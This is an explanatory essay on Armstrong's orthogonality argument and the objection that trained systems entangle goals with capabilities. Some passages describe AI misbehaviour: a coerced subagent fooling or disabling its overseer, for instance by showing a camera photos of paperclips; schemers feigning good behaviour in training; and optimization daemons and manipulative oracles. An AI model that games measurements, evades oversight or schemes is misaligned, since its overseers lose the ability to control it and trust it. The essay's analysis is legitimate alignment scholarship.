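# Can an AI's goals be swapped without changing its capabilities? Armstrong's argument and the entanglement objection

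## What Armstrong argued about changing an AI's goals

The orthogonality thesis, a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI), holds that an agent's intelligence and goals are independent. A highly intelligent AI could therefore pursue almost any goal, even one as pointless as counting grains of sand. People who worry about advanced AI cite the thesis to argue that a machine would not necessarily become moral just by becoming intelligent enough. The thesis also raises the more practical question of whether an engineer could change an AI's goals without changing its abilities.

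Armstrong's argument is about final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. An instrumental goal is only a means to something else. For example, someone who saves money to buy a house has saving as an instrumental goal, and will drop it if a relative gives them the house. A system's capabilities are how well it can predict, plan and act across many tasks, whatever its goals are.

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the orthogonality thesis its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will*. It says that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom pictured intelligence and goals as two axes of a graph on which nearly every point is a logically possible agent. By intelligence he meant "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which leaves open whether the goals are good. He allowed some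 exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for complex goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. An agent may also need to integrate its goals with its decision-making to count as having them, and that takes processing power. In a footnote he added that the thesis is about logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal might still be hard, even for someone who knew how to build the intelligence.

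In *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the claim from a strong one. The weak form is that an agent with a given goal can exist, provided the goal itself is tractable. The strong form adds that creating such an agent need be no harder than achieving the goal. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference by imagining aliens who offer people enormous wealth for every paperclip they make. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them. If the strong form is true, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as those well-paid humans. The strong form would be false if, say, the agent needed a blind spot to keep it from noticing that its goal was pointless, and the blind spot made it less intelligent. Both forms are claims about the whole space of possible designs, so neither requires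 every architecture to accept every goal.

Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took up the further question of whether people could build such agents. In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong (2013) argued first that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal can exist, then that people able to build human-level AI could give it an extremely broad range of goals, and finally that the same holds for superintelligent AI. He had posted a draft with the same title on the forum LessWrong the year before, noting that he was writing mainly for philosophers and not for AI programmers. Some people expect a clever enough AI to find the right morality, and he wanted to force them to argue for that expectation.

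Armstrong defines intelligence as efficiency, the ability to achieve goals in varied situations, and says neural networks and evolved algorithms could qualify. He informally treats an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, ice cream is among its goals. Because this test concerns behaviour, a system can pass it without storing its goal in any particular place.

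Armstrong's argument about what can exist starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that has unlimited computing power and maximises whatever reward signal its designer connects to it. Nobody can build AIXI, so Armstrong imagines asking an AIXI-like agent to design a smaller one that fits in the real world and serves the same goal. If the larger agent could succeed, the smaller one can exist. The thought experiment does not establish that it would succeed, but it has force because a sceptic has to make strong claims, for example that no course of reinforcement learning (training by reward) could ever produce a highly efficient agent with the goal in question.

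### The constructions

Armstrong makes several arguments about human-level AI, meaning AI that does any task at least as well as an average person, and describes them as generally independent of each other. The simplest concerns agents with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome. In the textbook version, the agent chooses the action *a* that maximizes the sum of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*) over all outcomes *o*. The probabilities P represent what the agent expects to happen, and U represents its goal. Replacing U with a different function changes the agent's goal but not how it plans.

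Armstrong writes that the thesis is "trivially true" for an agent built this way, provided the utility function is prescriptive, meaning that a programmer wrote it into the system. An observer can also use a utility function descriptively, to summarise preferences that arose in some other way, and then the machine may contain nothing to replace. Neural networks, genetic algorithms and humans have no written-in function, so Armstrong spends only two paragraphs on utility-function agents and the rest of the argument on what he calls "these harder circumstances".

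Armstrong next argues that if a person has a certain goal, and people can program AI, it is reasonable to assume that they can build a human-level AI with a similar goal. This follows directly for a whole brain emulation, a digital copy of a particular person's mind. For other designs, his grounds are weaker. Evolution has already produced humans, so an evolved human-like agent is possible, and designers are likely to imitate the only general intelligence they know. A single human example is enough for each goal, and his examples include religious saints, serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists. Builders could then extend the range of goals by reinforcement, such as rewarding a saintly AI for ever more saintly behaviour, or by running whole societies of AIs under evolutionary or social pressure.

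The emulation case is the strongest part of Armstrong's argument. It doesn't require separating goals from abilities, because an emulation of a saint copies the saint's abilities along with the saint's goals.

In the passage that looks most like swapping a goal inside a working mind, Armstrong suggests "surgery" on a charity worker, a utilitarian obsessed with saving lives in poorer countries who has no wish to meet the people saved. The surgery would replace "saving lives" with maximising the number of paperclips in the universe. The example is easier to accept because the worker doesn't want personal contact, so the original goal is already abstract and remote, and much of the planning that served it could presumably serve another. But Armstrong doesn't describe how the surgery would be done. He calls the idea "more speculative" and moves on to methods that he thinks would give similar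 results.

One of these methods leaves the capable mind's own final goal unchanged. A person with a gun to their head wants above all not to be shot, so they put great effort into whatever the gunman demands, and they are no less able than before. Armstrong proposes building both roles into one AI. A simple overseer measures progress towards some goal and punishes or erases the rest of the system, a human-level subagent, when progress falls short. The subagent cares most about its own survival, or about some other small thing the overseer controls. He also describes a gentler version modelled on employment, in which the subagent works for "money" that is just an internal reward channel. Armstrong argues that if the subagent were at all like a human, it would soon adopt the imposed goals as its own, as hostages sometimes adopt their captors' goals, and the overseer could then be removed.

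This works only if the overseer can measure the goal and the subagent cannot fool it. Armstrong discusses the danger of deception for superhuman AI, where a large committee of human-level AIs does the checking. He concedes that the arrangement fails if the system is "fantastically superhuman" enough to trick any such committee. The overseer also gives little support to Yudkowsky's strong form, since an agent that works under threat needs machinery that an agent with the goal built in would not.

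A cruder method is to add noise to an agent, by flipping some bits or introducing bugs, and see what goal it then pursues. Armstrong expects this to lower the agent's intelligence somewhat, and suggests using evolution or other improvements to raise it again, though he expects the repair to partly undo the change of goal. To widen the range of possible goals, he also describes an "anti-agent", whose sole goal is to frustrate another agent's plans, and a single algorithm in which two agents with different goals negotiate a joint one. Armstrong grants that all these methods together might not reach every goal, but thinks they would almost certainly reach any goal that humans can comprehend.

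Armstrong's main construction for superhuman AI uses an oracle, an AI that answers questions accurately, including questions about what an action would lead to. He attaches the oracle to a human-level AI with goal G. The human-level AI lists possible actions, asks the oracle what each would lead to, and picks the one that best serves G. Together they form a superintelligent agent with goal G, although the part that holds the goal has only human-level intelligence.

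Armstrong draws a more general point from this. Any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its actions and choose among them, so anyone who denies the thesis must believe that agents with certain goals have this skill but "automatically lose this ability if their goals were to change". He presents that consequence as counterintuitive and cites no evidence from built systems. This is the closest his argument comes to a claim about how changing a finished AI's goal affects its capabilities.

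### The limits of the claim

Armstrong writes near the start that the "Orthogonality thesis, taken literally, is false". He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the wish to be much less efficient, and goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes twenty years to check. He also declines to show that intelligence and goals can vary freely "in any dynamical sense". He claims only that an agent with a given combination of intelligence and goal can exist, which does not imply that one such agent can be turned into another.

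Armstrong is even more cautious about agents that people could build. He says his arguments make the thesis more likely for these agents but don't prove it, and he defends only the claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on final goals. In the 2012 draft, he had gone further and written that people able to build human-level AIs could build them with more or less any final goals.

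*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the weaker wording, "extremely little constraint", could mean that few combinations are impossible, or that knowing how intelligent an AI is gives almost no information about which goals it is likely to have. The constructions support only the first reading. Armstrong seems to accept this when he remarks that real designers' methods "will likely focus on a narrow target in the space of goals", and that for them the thesis is mainly a warning to work carefully on the goals they want. In a section he dropped before publication, he predicted that the thesis would narrow as people learned how AIs work in practice, and that by the eve of the first AIs it would have "pretty much collapsed", because the likely goals by then would be either those the designers wanted or specific errors.

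### Was the replaceable goal an assumption?

A common summary of the orthogonality thesis turns it into a claim about an AI's internal parts. Beren Millidge's post *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) opens with the common assumption that an AI's goals and its core intelligence "can be cleanly factored apart". In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) takes the thesis to separate intelligence from values, and argues that it does not apply to large language models because they absorb human values together with knowledge from human text. The summary fits a factored agent, whose world model, planner and goal are separate parts that can each be replaced.

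The summary misdescribes Armstrong's paper, or at best describes two paragraphs of it. The replaceable goal belongs to his utility-function argument, which he treats as the easy case before moving on. His draft supports the summary better, because it describes the goal as "packaged neatly and separately from the intelligence module", a phrase he cut from the published text. The surgery on the charity worker also needs something like a separable goal, but he calls the surgery speculative, and his other constructions do not depend on it.

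Millidge's post also distinguishes being able to design an AI for any goal from being able to switch an AI's goal while it runs. The word "orthogonality" is used for both. A reader objected that the design claim had always been the core of the thesis, and Millidge moved the distinction from a footnote into the main text. Further training is a third way to swap a goal.

A **design-time swap** means building a different, equally capable system with another goal, rather than altering a finished one. Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, gives a version for trained systems, in which developers can train a system to excel at maximising more or less any reward function. Dung leaves open whether this extends to the broad real-world abilities of a superintelligence. If only some reward functions can produce those abilities, they indirectly limit which goals a superintelligence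 can have.

A **run-time swap** replaces the goal inside a finished system without changing anything else. It requires a goal slot, a separate place in the system where the goal is stored.

A **retraining swap** changes a finished system's goal by training it further. This doesn't require a goal slot, but the training may also change the system's capabilities.

| Armstrong's construction | What changes | Swap it relies on |
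|---|---|---|
| Replacing a written-in utility function | The function alone | Design-time; run-time also works |
| Copying human motives | Which mind the builders copy or imitate | Design-time; retraining if they then push the goal further |
| Surgery on the charity worker | The goal inside a finished mind | Run-time |
| Overseer and subagent | The target that the overseer measures | Design-time; run-time for the overseer's target only |
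| Noise followed by repair | The whole system, first at random and then by selection or improvement | Closest to retraining |
| Oracle joined to a human-level AI | The human-level AI that does the choosing | Design-time |

Armstrong's thesis about human-level AI concerns which systems people could build, so showing that designers could swap one goal for another while designing a system is enough to establish it. Only surgery on an existing AI requires swapping the goal of a running system that wasn't assembled from separate parts. Critics attack this kind of swap when they argue that trained systems have no separate component that holds their goals.

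## The objection: trained systems learn goals and capabilities together

Critics of the replaceable goal start from how developers now make AI systems. Nobody writes a modern system's goal in one file and its planner in another. Developers take a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called weights, and run a training process that adjusts the weights together until the outputs score well. The same learned structure may then carry both the system's goals and its capabilities, so that changing one changes the other. This condition is called **entanglement**. At its strongest, the objection runs as follows:

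1. An agent that can plan afresh for any goal needs far more computation and knowledge than an agent specialised for one goal.
2. Developers have limited computation and data, so training tends to produce specialised structure: habits, estimates and knowledge that suit the goals it rewarded.
3. Much of a trained system's capability consists of this specialised structure.
4. Structure that suits one goal serves most other goals worse.
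5. Therefore nobody can replace the goal of a capable trained system and leave its capabilities as they were.

How far the conclusion holds depends on how much of the capability is specialised and how badly that part serves a new goal. As it stands, the argument counts only against the run-time swap. To rule out the retraining swap as well, a critic must add that further training cannot change the goal without disturbing much of the rest. Ruling out the design-time swap requires the claim that the available training methods produce capable systems for some goals and not for others. Only this last claim would count against what Armstrong said people could build.

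### How a reward gets into the weights

Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive* explains the mechanism. If a factored agent is given a new reward function, its next plan will serve the new goal. In much of reinforcement learning, however, the agent learns a policy, which maps situations directly to actions, or a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation or action. The agent acts on these without planning, and they work only for the reward they were trained on.

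A made-up example illustrates the difference. An agent moves left or right along a corridor of five cells. Entering cell 1 or cell 5 ends the episode, and entering cell 5 gives a reward of 1. With a discount of 0.9, the value of a move is its immediate reward plus 0.9 times the value of the best move from the next cell. Moving right from cell 4 has a value of 1. Moving left from cell 4 has a value of 0.81, because the agent can turn round and reach cell 5 on its third move. The agent learns six such values in training, one for each of the two moves from cells 2, 3 and 4.

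| Move | Stored value (reward in cell 5) | Correct value after the reward moves to cell 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right from cell 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Right from cell 3 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| Right from cell 2 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Left from cell 4 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Left from cell 3 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| Left from cell 2 | 0 | 1 |

If the reward moves to cell 1, a planner with a map of the corridor turns round at once, because the map is still accurate. The agent with stored values still goes right from every inner cell, walks into cell 5 and earns nothing. Four of its six values are now wrong, and the other two are correct only because the corridor is symmetrical.

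No single entry in the table holds the goal, so there is nothing to swap. Retraining can correct the values, but the agent has to make some random moves to find the new reward. If it always chose the move with the highest value, it would never go left from cell 2, because that move has a stored value of 0 and the value of the alternative always stays slightly above 0.

Developers accept this inflexibility because planning at every step takes an enormous amount of computation. A policy or value function lets the agent do most of that computation once, during training, and reuse the results. Millidge calls this amortising, and considers it worthwhile for an agent with one task or a few similar ones.

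Training can also narrow what the agent knows. Millidge's example is the original deep Q-learning work, which trained networks from reward alone. Such a network learns only what helps it earn that reward, and nobody can later recover from it what it didn't learn. Suppose the corridor had painted walls whose colours didn't affect the reward. The agent would not learn to record the colours, so if its new goal were to find a red wall, it would lack the necessary knowledge as well as the right values.

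Millidge treats entanglement as a matter of degree. Fully separating goals from capabilities gives a system the most flexibility but the least efficiency, and both humans and powerful deep learning systems fall somewhere along this trade-off. Millidge connects it to the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which no learning method beats the others when averaged over every possible problem. That average includes countless problems with no pattern, so the theorem is little help in estimating how much efficiency a system would lose by being flexible across the goals people might actually give an AI. Millidge leaves that question open and calls it the important one.

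### Is there a goal slot?

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, use Millidge's argument to deny that trained systems will have a goal slot. They are responding to the worry that an AI will scheme, behaving well during training in order to gain power later. One argument for expecting this is that a schemer could have almost any goal, while a well-behaved system needs a fairly specific one, so training can produce a schemer in more ways. Belrose and Pope think much of this argument's appeal comes from picturing the goal as a separate item that explains the rest of the system's behaviour. They reply that training a whole network for a particular task generally works better than assembling one from reusable modules.

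They also argue that a component that looks like a goal may not determine what the system does. In their example, a hospital's planning system uses a language model to generate operation plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. If it considers enough plans, it may pick one in which staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, because the scorer happens to underrate that plan's risk. The scorer is a swappable part, and an engineer could easily replace it, but could not tell from the new scorer alone what the system would then pursue.

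Belrose and Pope prefer what they call goal reductionism. On this view, a trained system has many habits that different situations trigger, and talk of its goal just summarises the resulting behaviour. This is closer to Armstrong's view than it sounds, since his test for goals is also behavioural. But if goal reductionism is right, a system's goal can't be changed by editing one component.

Belrose and Pope took the phrase "goal slot" from the report on scheming that they criticise. Joe Carlsmith treats the existence of such a slot as a very open question in one section of that report, *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness* (2023). A system with clean goal-directedness has a goal and a separate engine for pursuing it. In a messy system, the apparent goal emerges from a tangle of habits, impulses and desires, and it is hard to say which parts are goals and which are beliefs or skills. Carlsmith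 puts humans somewhere in the middle of this spectrum. People can work out how to do an unfamiliar task from a description, so they have some kind of "repurposable instrumental reasoning engine", and Carlsmith expects AIs with human-level abilities across many tasks to have one too. But people also rely on local habits. A bond trader with well-trained instincts will often beat one who reasons through every trade, though the same instincts might fail in cryptocurrency markets.

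Carlsmith uses two imaginary applicants for a job on a factory farm to show how a trait like compassion can affect both what someone wants and how well they work. Bob and Fred have similar intelligence, stamina and fitness. Bob is a soft-hearted animal rights advocate who wants the wages to donate to animal welfare causes. Fred doesn't care about animals or money, but loves doing the farm's tasks as efficiently as possible. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion will make him gentler in pushing animals into cages, and horror and disgust will distract him.

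Bob's case casts doubt on Armstrong's remark that a gun to the head leaves a person's ability unchanged. Bob's general intelligence is intact, but he is worse at this job than someone who enjoys it. Carlsmith also mentions people who work well for reasons outside the job, such as spies in governments they despise, so the size of the effect must vary. He concludes that a small adjustment to a trained AI's weights may not smoothly redirect the whole system to a new goal. Changing the goal might also require reworking the system's habits, tastes and patterns of attention. That would make it harder, but not impossible, to swap goals by retraining.

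### Values as a guide to what matters

Heylighen goes further, claiming that an intelligence with no built-in values could not cope with the real world. In living things, knowledge and values evolved together because both helped organisms survive, so in them "intelligence is inherently value-laden". A bitter taste, for example, is both a dislike and a prediction that the food may be poisonous. Vision picks out dangers and opportunities and largely ignores the background, so an organism's values guide what it pays attention to.

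An agent without such a filter would have to examine every sequence of events that might matter, which Heylighen calls the frame problem. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, allows about 4 × 10^88 sequences. Chess players avoid most of that search by using rules of thumb to judge which positions are promising, but those rules depend on the player's goal. The rule that a queen is worth about nine pawns would mislead someone playing the variant in which the first player to lose all their pieces wins.

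This strengthens the case against the run-time swap, because even an agent that plans may depend on shortcuts that suit its old goal. It is a much weaker argument against the design-time swap. The frame problem shows that a capable agent needs some sense of what is relevant to its goal, but an agent trained for the losing variant of chess would learn different shortcuts. Heylighen's argument about large language models depends on their having learned from human text.

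### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the obliqueness thesis in 2024. Taylor rejects both Yudkowsky's strong form of orthogonality and the opposite idea that all minds arrive at the same goals as they become more intelligent. Taylor holds that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay fixed, because some components mix the two. Taylor presents the supporting arguments as intuitive considerations rather than rigorous proofs.

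One argument for entanglement is mathematical. Suppose a utility-maximising agent scores each action *a* by the sum of P(*w*) × U(*a*, *w*), where *w* ranges over the ways the world might be. If we double the probability of some of those worlds, halve the utility of everything that happens in them, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, every product P × U changes by the same factor, so the agent makes exactly the same choices. An observer therefore can't separate the agent's beliefs from its goal using behaviour alone. A builder could still store the two separately, so this is more a problem for finding the goal in a finished system than for designing one.

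Taylor's argument from ontology is about the reverse of the swap problem, whether an agent's capabilities can grow without changing its goal. An agent's ontology is its inventory of the kinds of things that exist, and its goal has to be about something in it. As agents become more intelligent, they tend to adopt more accurate ontologies, in which the things they cared about may have no clear place. "Paperclip" is a natural category for a mind at roughly human level, but perhaps not for one that thinks in terms of fundamental physics. The agent would need to translate its old goal into its new ontology, and Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method. If there is none, making an agent more capable can change its goal even when nobody is trying to. The argument doesn't depend on the agent being a neural network.

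Taylor also argues from description length, the size of the shortest program that would produce an agent. On Taylor's reading, the strong form implies that

length(agent) ≈ length(intelligence) + length(goal) + a constant.

A goal may reuse concepts that the mind pursuing it already contains. For a mind that works by finding analogies between algebraic structures and the world, a goal about such structures would take little extra code. Some combinations of mind and goal therefore need less code than others, and may be more likely to arise.

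This counts against the equation, but less clearly against Yudkowsky's own wording, which rules out only extra difficulty. For some goals, shared concepts make the description of the whole system shorter than the sum of the separate descriptions of its goal and its capabilities. No goal requires more than that sum, because a planner could still accept any goal as an input. Description length also ignores running time, so such a planner could be short to write but too slow to be useful, which was Millidge's complaint.

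In a later comment, Taylor applied the objection to reinforcement learning, calling the method a "non-orthogonal architecture". The example is an agent that learns to play the video game *Minecraft*. Rewarding it only for beating the game matches the designer's goal exactly, but Taylor says this fails in practice. Rewarding useful steps, such as exploring and collecting resources, makes the agent much more likely to win, even though its reward doesn't measure winning. This technique is called reward shaping.

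This argument bears most directly on the design-time swap because, according to it, one training method produces more capable agents for some reward functions than for others. How widely it applies depends on whether designers can change the reward during training. They might reward exploration first and switch to rewarding victory once the agent can win. Victory would then be a difficult goal to train from scratch, but still a possible one. Taylor suggests that orthogonality holds for almost no architectures, but grants that it may hold for some.

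### Whom the critics are answering

None of these critics makes Armstrong's paper the main target.

| Critic | Claim under attack | Swap that the argument counts against |
|---|---|---|
| *Orthogonality is expensive* | The common picture of a separable goal | Run-time |
| Belrose and Pope | The counting argument for scheming | Run-time |
| Carlsmith | A habit of speech among AI safety researchers | Run-time; retraining by small adjustments |
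| Heylighen | Bostrom's thesis | Run-time; design-time for systems that learn from human text |
| Taylor's obliqueness thesis | Yudkowsky's strong form | Run-time; also keeping a goal fixed as capabilities grow |
| Taylor's later comment | Orthogonality within a single architecture | Design-time |

Other writers do address Armstrong by name. Gillis (2016), in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, credits Bostrom and Armstrong with popularising a formal restatement of David Hume's view that values and rationality are independent. Gillis also raises the problem of changing ontologies, eight years before Taylor. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises Armstrong's paper at length for language that blurs possibility and likelihood, but not for ignoring entanglement.

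Readers of Armstrong's 2012 draft raised the closest thing to the modern objection. One cited the "Interdependency Thesis" of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and said that intelligence and goals would, in practice, be highly correlated in some complex way. This reader thought the space of all possible minds had little relevance to real AI, just as the space of all arrangements of a person's molecules has little relevance to the children that person might have. Another suggested that an efficient agent with the wrong goal might be unstable, so that any small drift would carry it towards the right one. Armstrong replied that such arguments could wait until the foundations were in place.

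### Entanglement is not convergence

The suggestion about drift goes beyond entanglement because it concerns where goals will end up, not only whether they change together with capabilities. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 post that draws on the philosopher Nick Land, accepts Taylor's position as the "weak version" of its own argument, then argues that entanglement pushes goals in a particular direction. Among agents that improve themselves and compete, those that value intelligence for its own sake should tend to beat those with a fixed and trivial goal. An agent devoted to paperclips would have to keep translating "paperclip" into its latest understanding of physics, work that its rivals would not have to do. The post therefore expects the winners to converge on increasing intelligence, which it distinguishes sharply from converging on human morality.

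The argument depends on sustained competition, and the post concedes that an agent with a trivial goal might win early and suppress its rivals. It also depends on translation being a large enough disadvantage to decide the contest, but the post does not measure that disadvantage.

The corridor shows that entanglement can occur without convergence. If one agent is trained with the reward in cell 5 and another with the reward in cell 1, they will be equally capable and have opposite goals, but no one can replace either agent's goal separately from its capabilities. Convergence could also occur without entanglement, if competition eliminated every factored agent except those whose goal slots happened to contain a love of intelligence. An engineer could still have given any of the survivors a different goal.

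Entanglement also does not by itself make AI safer. Heylighen draws the reassuring conclusion that language models will give ethical answers by default. A reader of Millidge's post drew the more mixed conclusion that a chatbot would take easily to banter but not to seeking power, while the reverse would be true of an agent trained to win games.

Armstrong's paper distinguishes two ways his thesis about superintelligent AI could fail. "Convergence" means that every superintelligence people design would have one of a small set of goals, and "incompleteness" means that large categories of goals would be out of reach. He argues mostly against convergence and admits that his argument works less well against incompleteness, since it is more plausible that some kinds of goals would be unreachable. If entanglement restricts which goals training can combine with high capability, it would cause the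 thesis to fail through incompleteness.

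## Replies to the objection, and the critics' answers

### Some design for each goal

The simplest defence of Armstrong is that the orthogonality thesis claims too little for entanglement to refute it. Compare two statements:

- For every goal, some possible agent pursues it with great skill.
- For every skilled agent and every goal, an engineer could give the agent that goal and leave its skill unchanged.

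The thesis is the first statement, and entanglement counts against the second. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum made this reply to *Orthogonality is expensive*, arguing that even if combining a dumb industrial control system with a smart, friendly AI does no harm, someone might build a smart industrial control system another way, and it could still be deadly. Millidge came to think the post needed a better word than "orthogonality" and suggested "well factoredness".

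Yudkowsky gives AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI with limited computing time, as an example of a design that doesn't suit every goal. It can pursue only goals about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and would be hard to adapt to the goal of making huge diamonds. A commenter on Armstrong's 2012 draft pointed out the same limitation in AIXI itself, and Armstrong accepted the correction. In the published paper, his argument from AIXI covers only "measurable" goals, and a footnote sets aside the problem of how to measure them.

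Critics answer that we can infer little from such a modest claim about the systems people are likely to build. Another reader on the Effective Altruism Forum called it "trivially true", since it requires only that an AI with the goal is physically possible. Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, objects to using ideal agents as evidence. Maximising expected utility exactly takes an impossible amount of computation in a complex world, so an argument that starts from such agents assumes extreme intelligence. The harder question is which goals an agent with limited computation can have. Yudkowsky answers that nobody knows of a reason why an ideal agent that maximises worthwhile happiness should have a practical counterpart and an ideal paperclip maximiser should not. That puts the burden of proof on the critics, but it doesn't show that the practical counterparts are equally easy to build.

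One of Yudkowsky's arguments relies on the number of possible minds. If a million bits describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and the claim that at least one has a given property has that many chances to be true. In *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, an online exchange with a reader named Anton Geraschenko, the argument's defender conceded that it "doesn't finish the story", because it would prove too much if it did. Geraschenko replied that the alternatives to orthogonality include entanglement as well as inevitability, the idea that every AI ends up with the same goals.

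Yudkowsky regards the strong form as a nontrivial claim. He says it would be wrong if agents had special difficulty keeping a goal, or building successors that shared it, unless the goal was to be nice to all sapient life. Taylor's problem of translating a goal into a new ontology is roughly this kind of difficulty, but it would affect the goal of kindness as well as the goal of making paperclips.

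Armstrong faced the charge of triviality in response to *Non-orthogonality implies uncontrollable superintelligence* (2012), where he argued that if every superintelligence will adopt the true morality, then its creators can do nothing to prevent it. Yudkowsky commented that anyone who believes in this convergence must think it "mysteriously impossible" to build a system that lists actions, predicts their results and chooses among them by any other criterion. Another commenter, Wei Dai, described how it could be impossible without being mysterious. Perhaps the only practical routes to superintelligence, such as evolution or uploading the smartest humans, severely limit its goals, and perhaps general-purpose planners remain worse than humans until a superintelligence already exists. If defenders of the orthogonality thesis mean only theoretical possibility, Dai asked, "who are they arguing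 against?"

An existence claim isn't trivial to someone who denies it. Elsewhere in the thread, Armstrong mentioned moral realists who doubt that AI could become very powerful. His published paper cites A. Kornai, a writer on AI morality who starts from a philosophical argument that every agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being.

But the existence reply defends only part of Armstrong's argument. He describes his question, "what systems of motivations could we actually code into a putative AI", as mainly empirical. If Dai's scenario came true, Armstrong would be wrong about what people could build, though Bostrom would still be right about what is possible. Entanglement makes the scenario easier to imagine but doesn't establish it, because developers may struggle to give a finished system a new goal that they could easily have trained into it from the start.

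The section that Armstrong cut from his draft also contains a more cautious version, the "Bayesian Orthogonality thesis". This is the claim that, as far as anyone can tell before AIs are built, people could build superintelligent ones with almost any goals. Because this thesis is partly a statement of ignorance, evidence about how training works can overturn it.

### Supplying the goal from outside

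Armstrong's composite systems seem to escape the objection because their goals can be changed without altering the capable part. A gunman can redirect a hostage without changing the hostage's brain, and an oracle can answer questions for an AI with any goal. None of the critics examines these systems, so applying the objection to them requires some inference.

Suppose a human-level AI with goal G uses the oracle to choose a plan with 20 steps and 10 options at each step. There are 10^20 possible plans, so if the AI asked about a million of them, it would check only one in a hundred trillion. The AI would do far better to choose one step at a time, asking how well G could be achieved after each option, which takes only 10 × 20 = 200 questions. But to answer them, the oracle must work out the best way to pursue G from that point, so it has to be a planner that accepts G as an input. If it had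 learned to predict only what mattered for a few goals, it couldn't do this for the others.

The combined system is therefore superintelligent for any goal only if the oracle's abilities are already general. Armstrong finds it implausible that nobody could repurpose a superintelligence's planning abilities, but a critic who accepts entanglement already believes that something similar is true of many trained systems. The overseer has the same limitation, because threatening the subagent gives it a reason to do the job but doesn't give it the necessary skills.

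Even if the overseer can measure the goal, as the scheme requires, the subagent has a reason to satisfy the measurement whether or not that achieves the goal. If the overseer counts paperclips through a camera, the subagent may be able to fool it with a photograph of paperclips. By Armstrong's own behavioural test, the system's goal would then be to make the camera register paperclips. The internal reward channel, which Armstrong describes as "perfectly aligning the incentives", aligns the subagent only with what the overseer detects. That may be good enough for winning at chess, but it is much less promising for a goal like sainthood, because a camera can't easily distinguish a kind act from one that only looks kind.

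The subagent also has a goal of its own, which creates another problem. A subagent whose main goal is to survive could obey the overseer or disable it. Taylor makes a related argument about simple designs that separate an AI's beliefs from its values. With enough computing power, a search inside such a system may find a sub-process, called an optimization daemon, that has different goals and outcompetes the original system. Taylor also describes an oracle that manipulates real-world events to make its predictions come true. Taylor concludes that a realistic way to separate beliefs from values, if one exists, will look quite different from the obvious one. One reader was confident that designers could build a kind of immune system against daemons, but didn't describe how it would work.

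Armstrong describes two other schemes for AIs that are too intelligent to coerce. In one, people promise a moral AI something so valuable that it agrees to serve goal G for a day. They switch it off before they have to keep the promise, then start a new copy the next morning. In the other, the AI's own goals concern a fictional world that people control, such as a game, and people trade favours in the game for advice about the real world. Both schemes leave the AI's final goal unchanged, so they don't require separating it from the AI's capabilities. Armstrong admits that these tricks "may or may not work". The first depends on a superintelligent AI not guessing that the promise will be broken.

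The composites show that people can redirect a capable system even if it has no separate goal component. But they start with a system that already has general abilities, so they leave open whether people could redirect it towards any goal they chose.

### Turning general reasoning to new tasks

Highly capable AIs may well have such general abilities. Carlsmith argues that people want AIs that can do many things and adapt to unexpected obstacles, and that this favours explicit reasoning about means and ends over habits that work only in familiar situations. He contrasts such AIs with AlphaStar, an AI trained to play the video game *StarCraft*, which adapts its play to win but is brittle in other ways. The entanglement objection is much stronger for a system like AlphaStar than for one that can do scientific research, run a business and learn a new game from its rules.

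Yudkowsky illustrates how reasoning can be independent of motive by imagining aliens who pay a fortune for each paperclip. To earn the money, people would have to estimate how many paperclips each plan would produce and find one that produces a lot. The answers are the same whether someone wants paperclips or wants to be paid.

Yudkowsky also applies this to useful traits. A critic might expect a paperclip maximiser to neglect electromagnetism because it lacks curiosity, and so to fall behind more curious agents. Yudkowsky replies that if studying electromagnetism leads to more paperclips, an agent that understands this as well as the critic does will study it anyway. The reply is convincing for an agent with plenty of time to think. For an agent with less time, working out the value of each line of research would take too long, so it may depend on curiosity to decide what to study, just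 as Carlsmith's bond trader depends on instinct. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that an agent can do science without valuing it for its own sake, but denies that this settles which kind of agent would win a long competition.

A more practical version of the argument uses large language models. Developers train them on a wide variety of text and tasks, and a user then describes the current task in words. The weights stay the same whether the user wants a poem or a tax calculation. Even the agent in the corridor could switch targets at once if it had trained with the reward at each end and stored a separate set of values for each.

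This flexibility has limits. The corridor agent would have no stored values for a reward in the middle. A reader of *Orthogonality is expensive* suggested that large general-purpose models can pursue any goal that is plausible given their training data, which roughly means any goal a human might have. The reader thought this was most true before developers apply reinforcement learning based on outcomes, and guessed that some of the flexibility would survive it. Human goals are varied and include most of Armstrong's examples. A goal unlike anything in human writing would better test whether the model's reasoning is fully general or only very widely practised.

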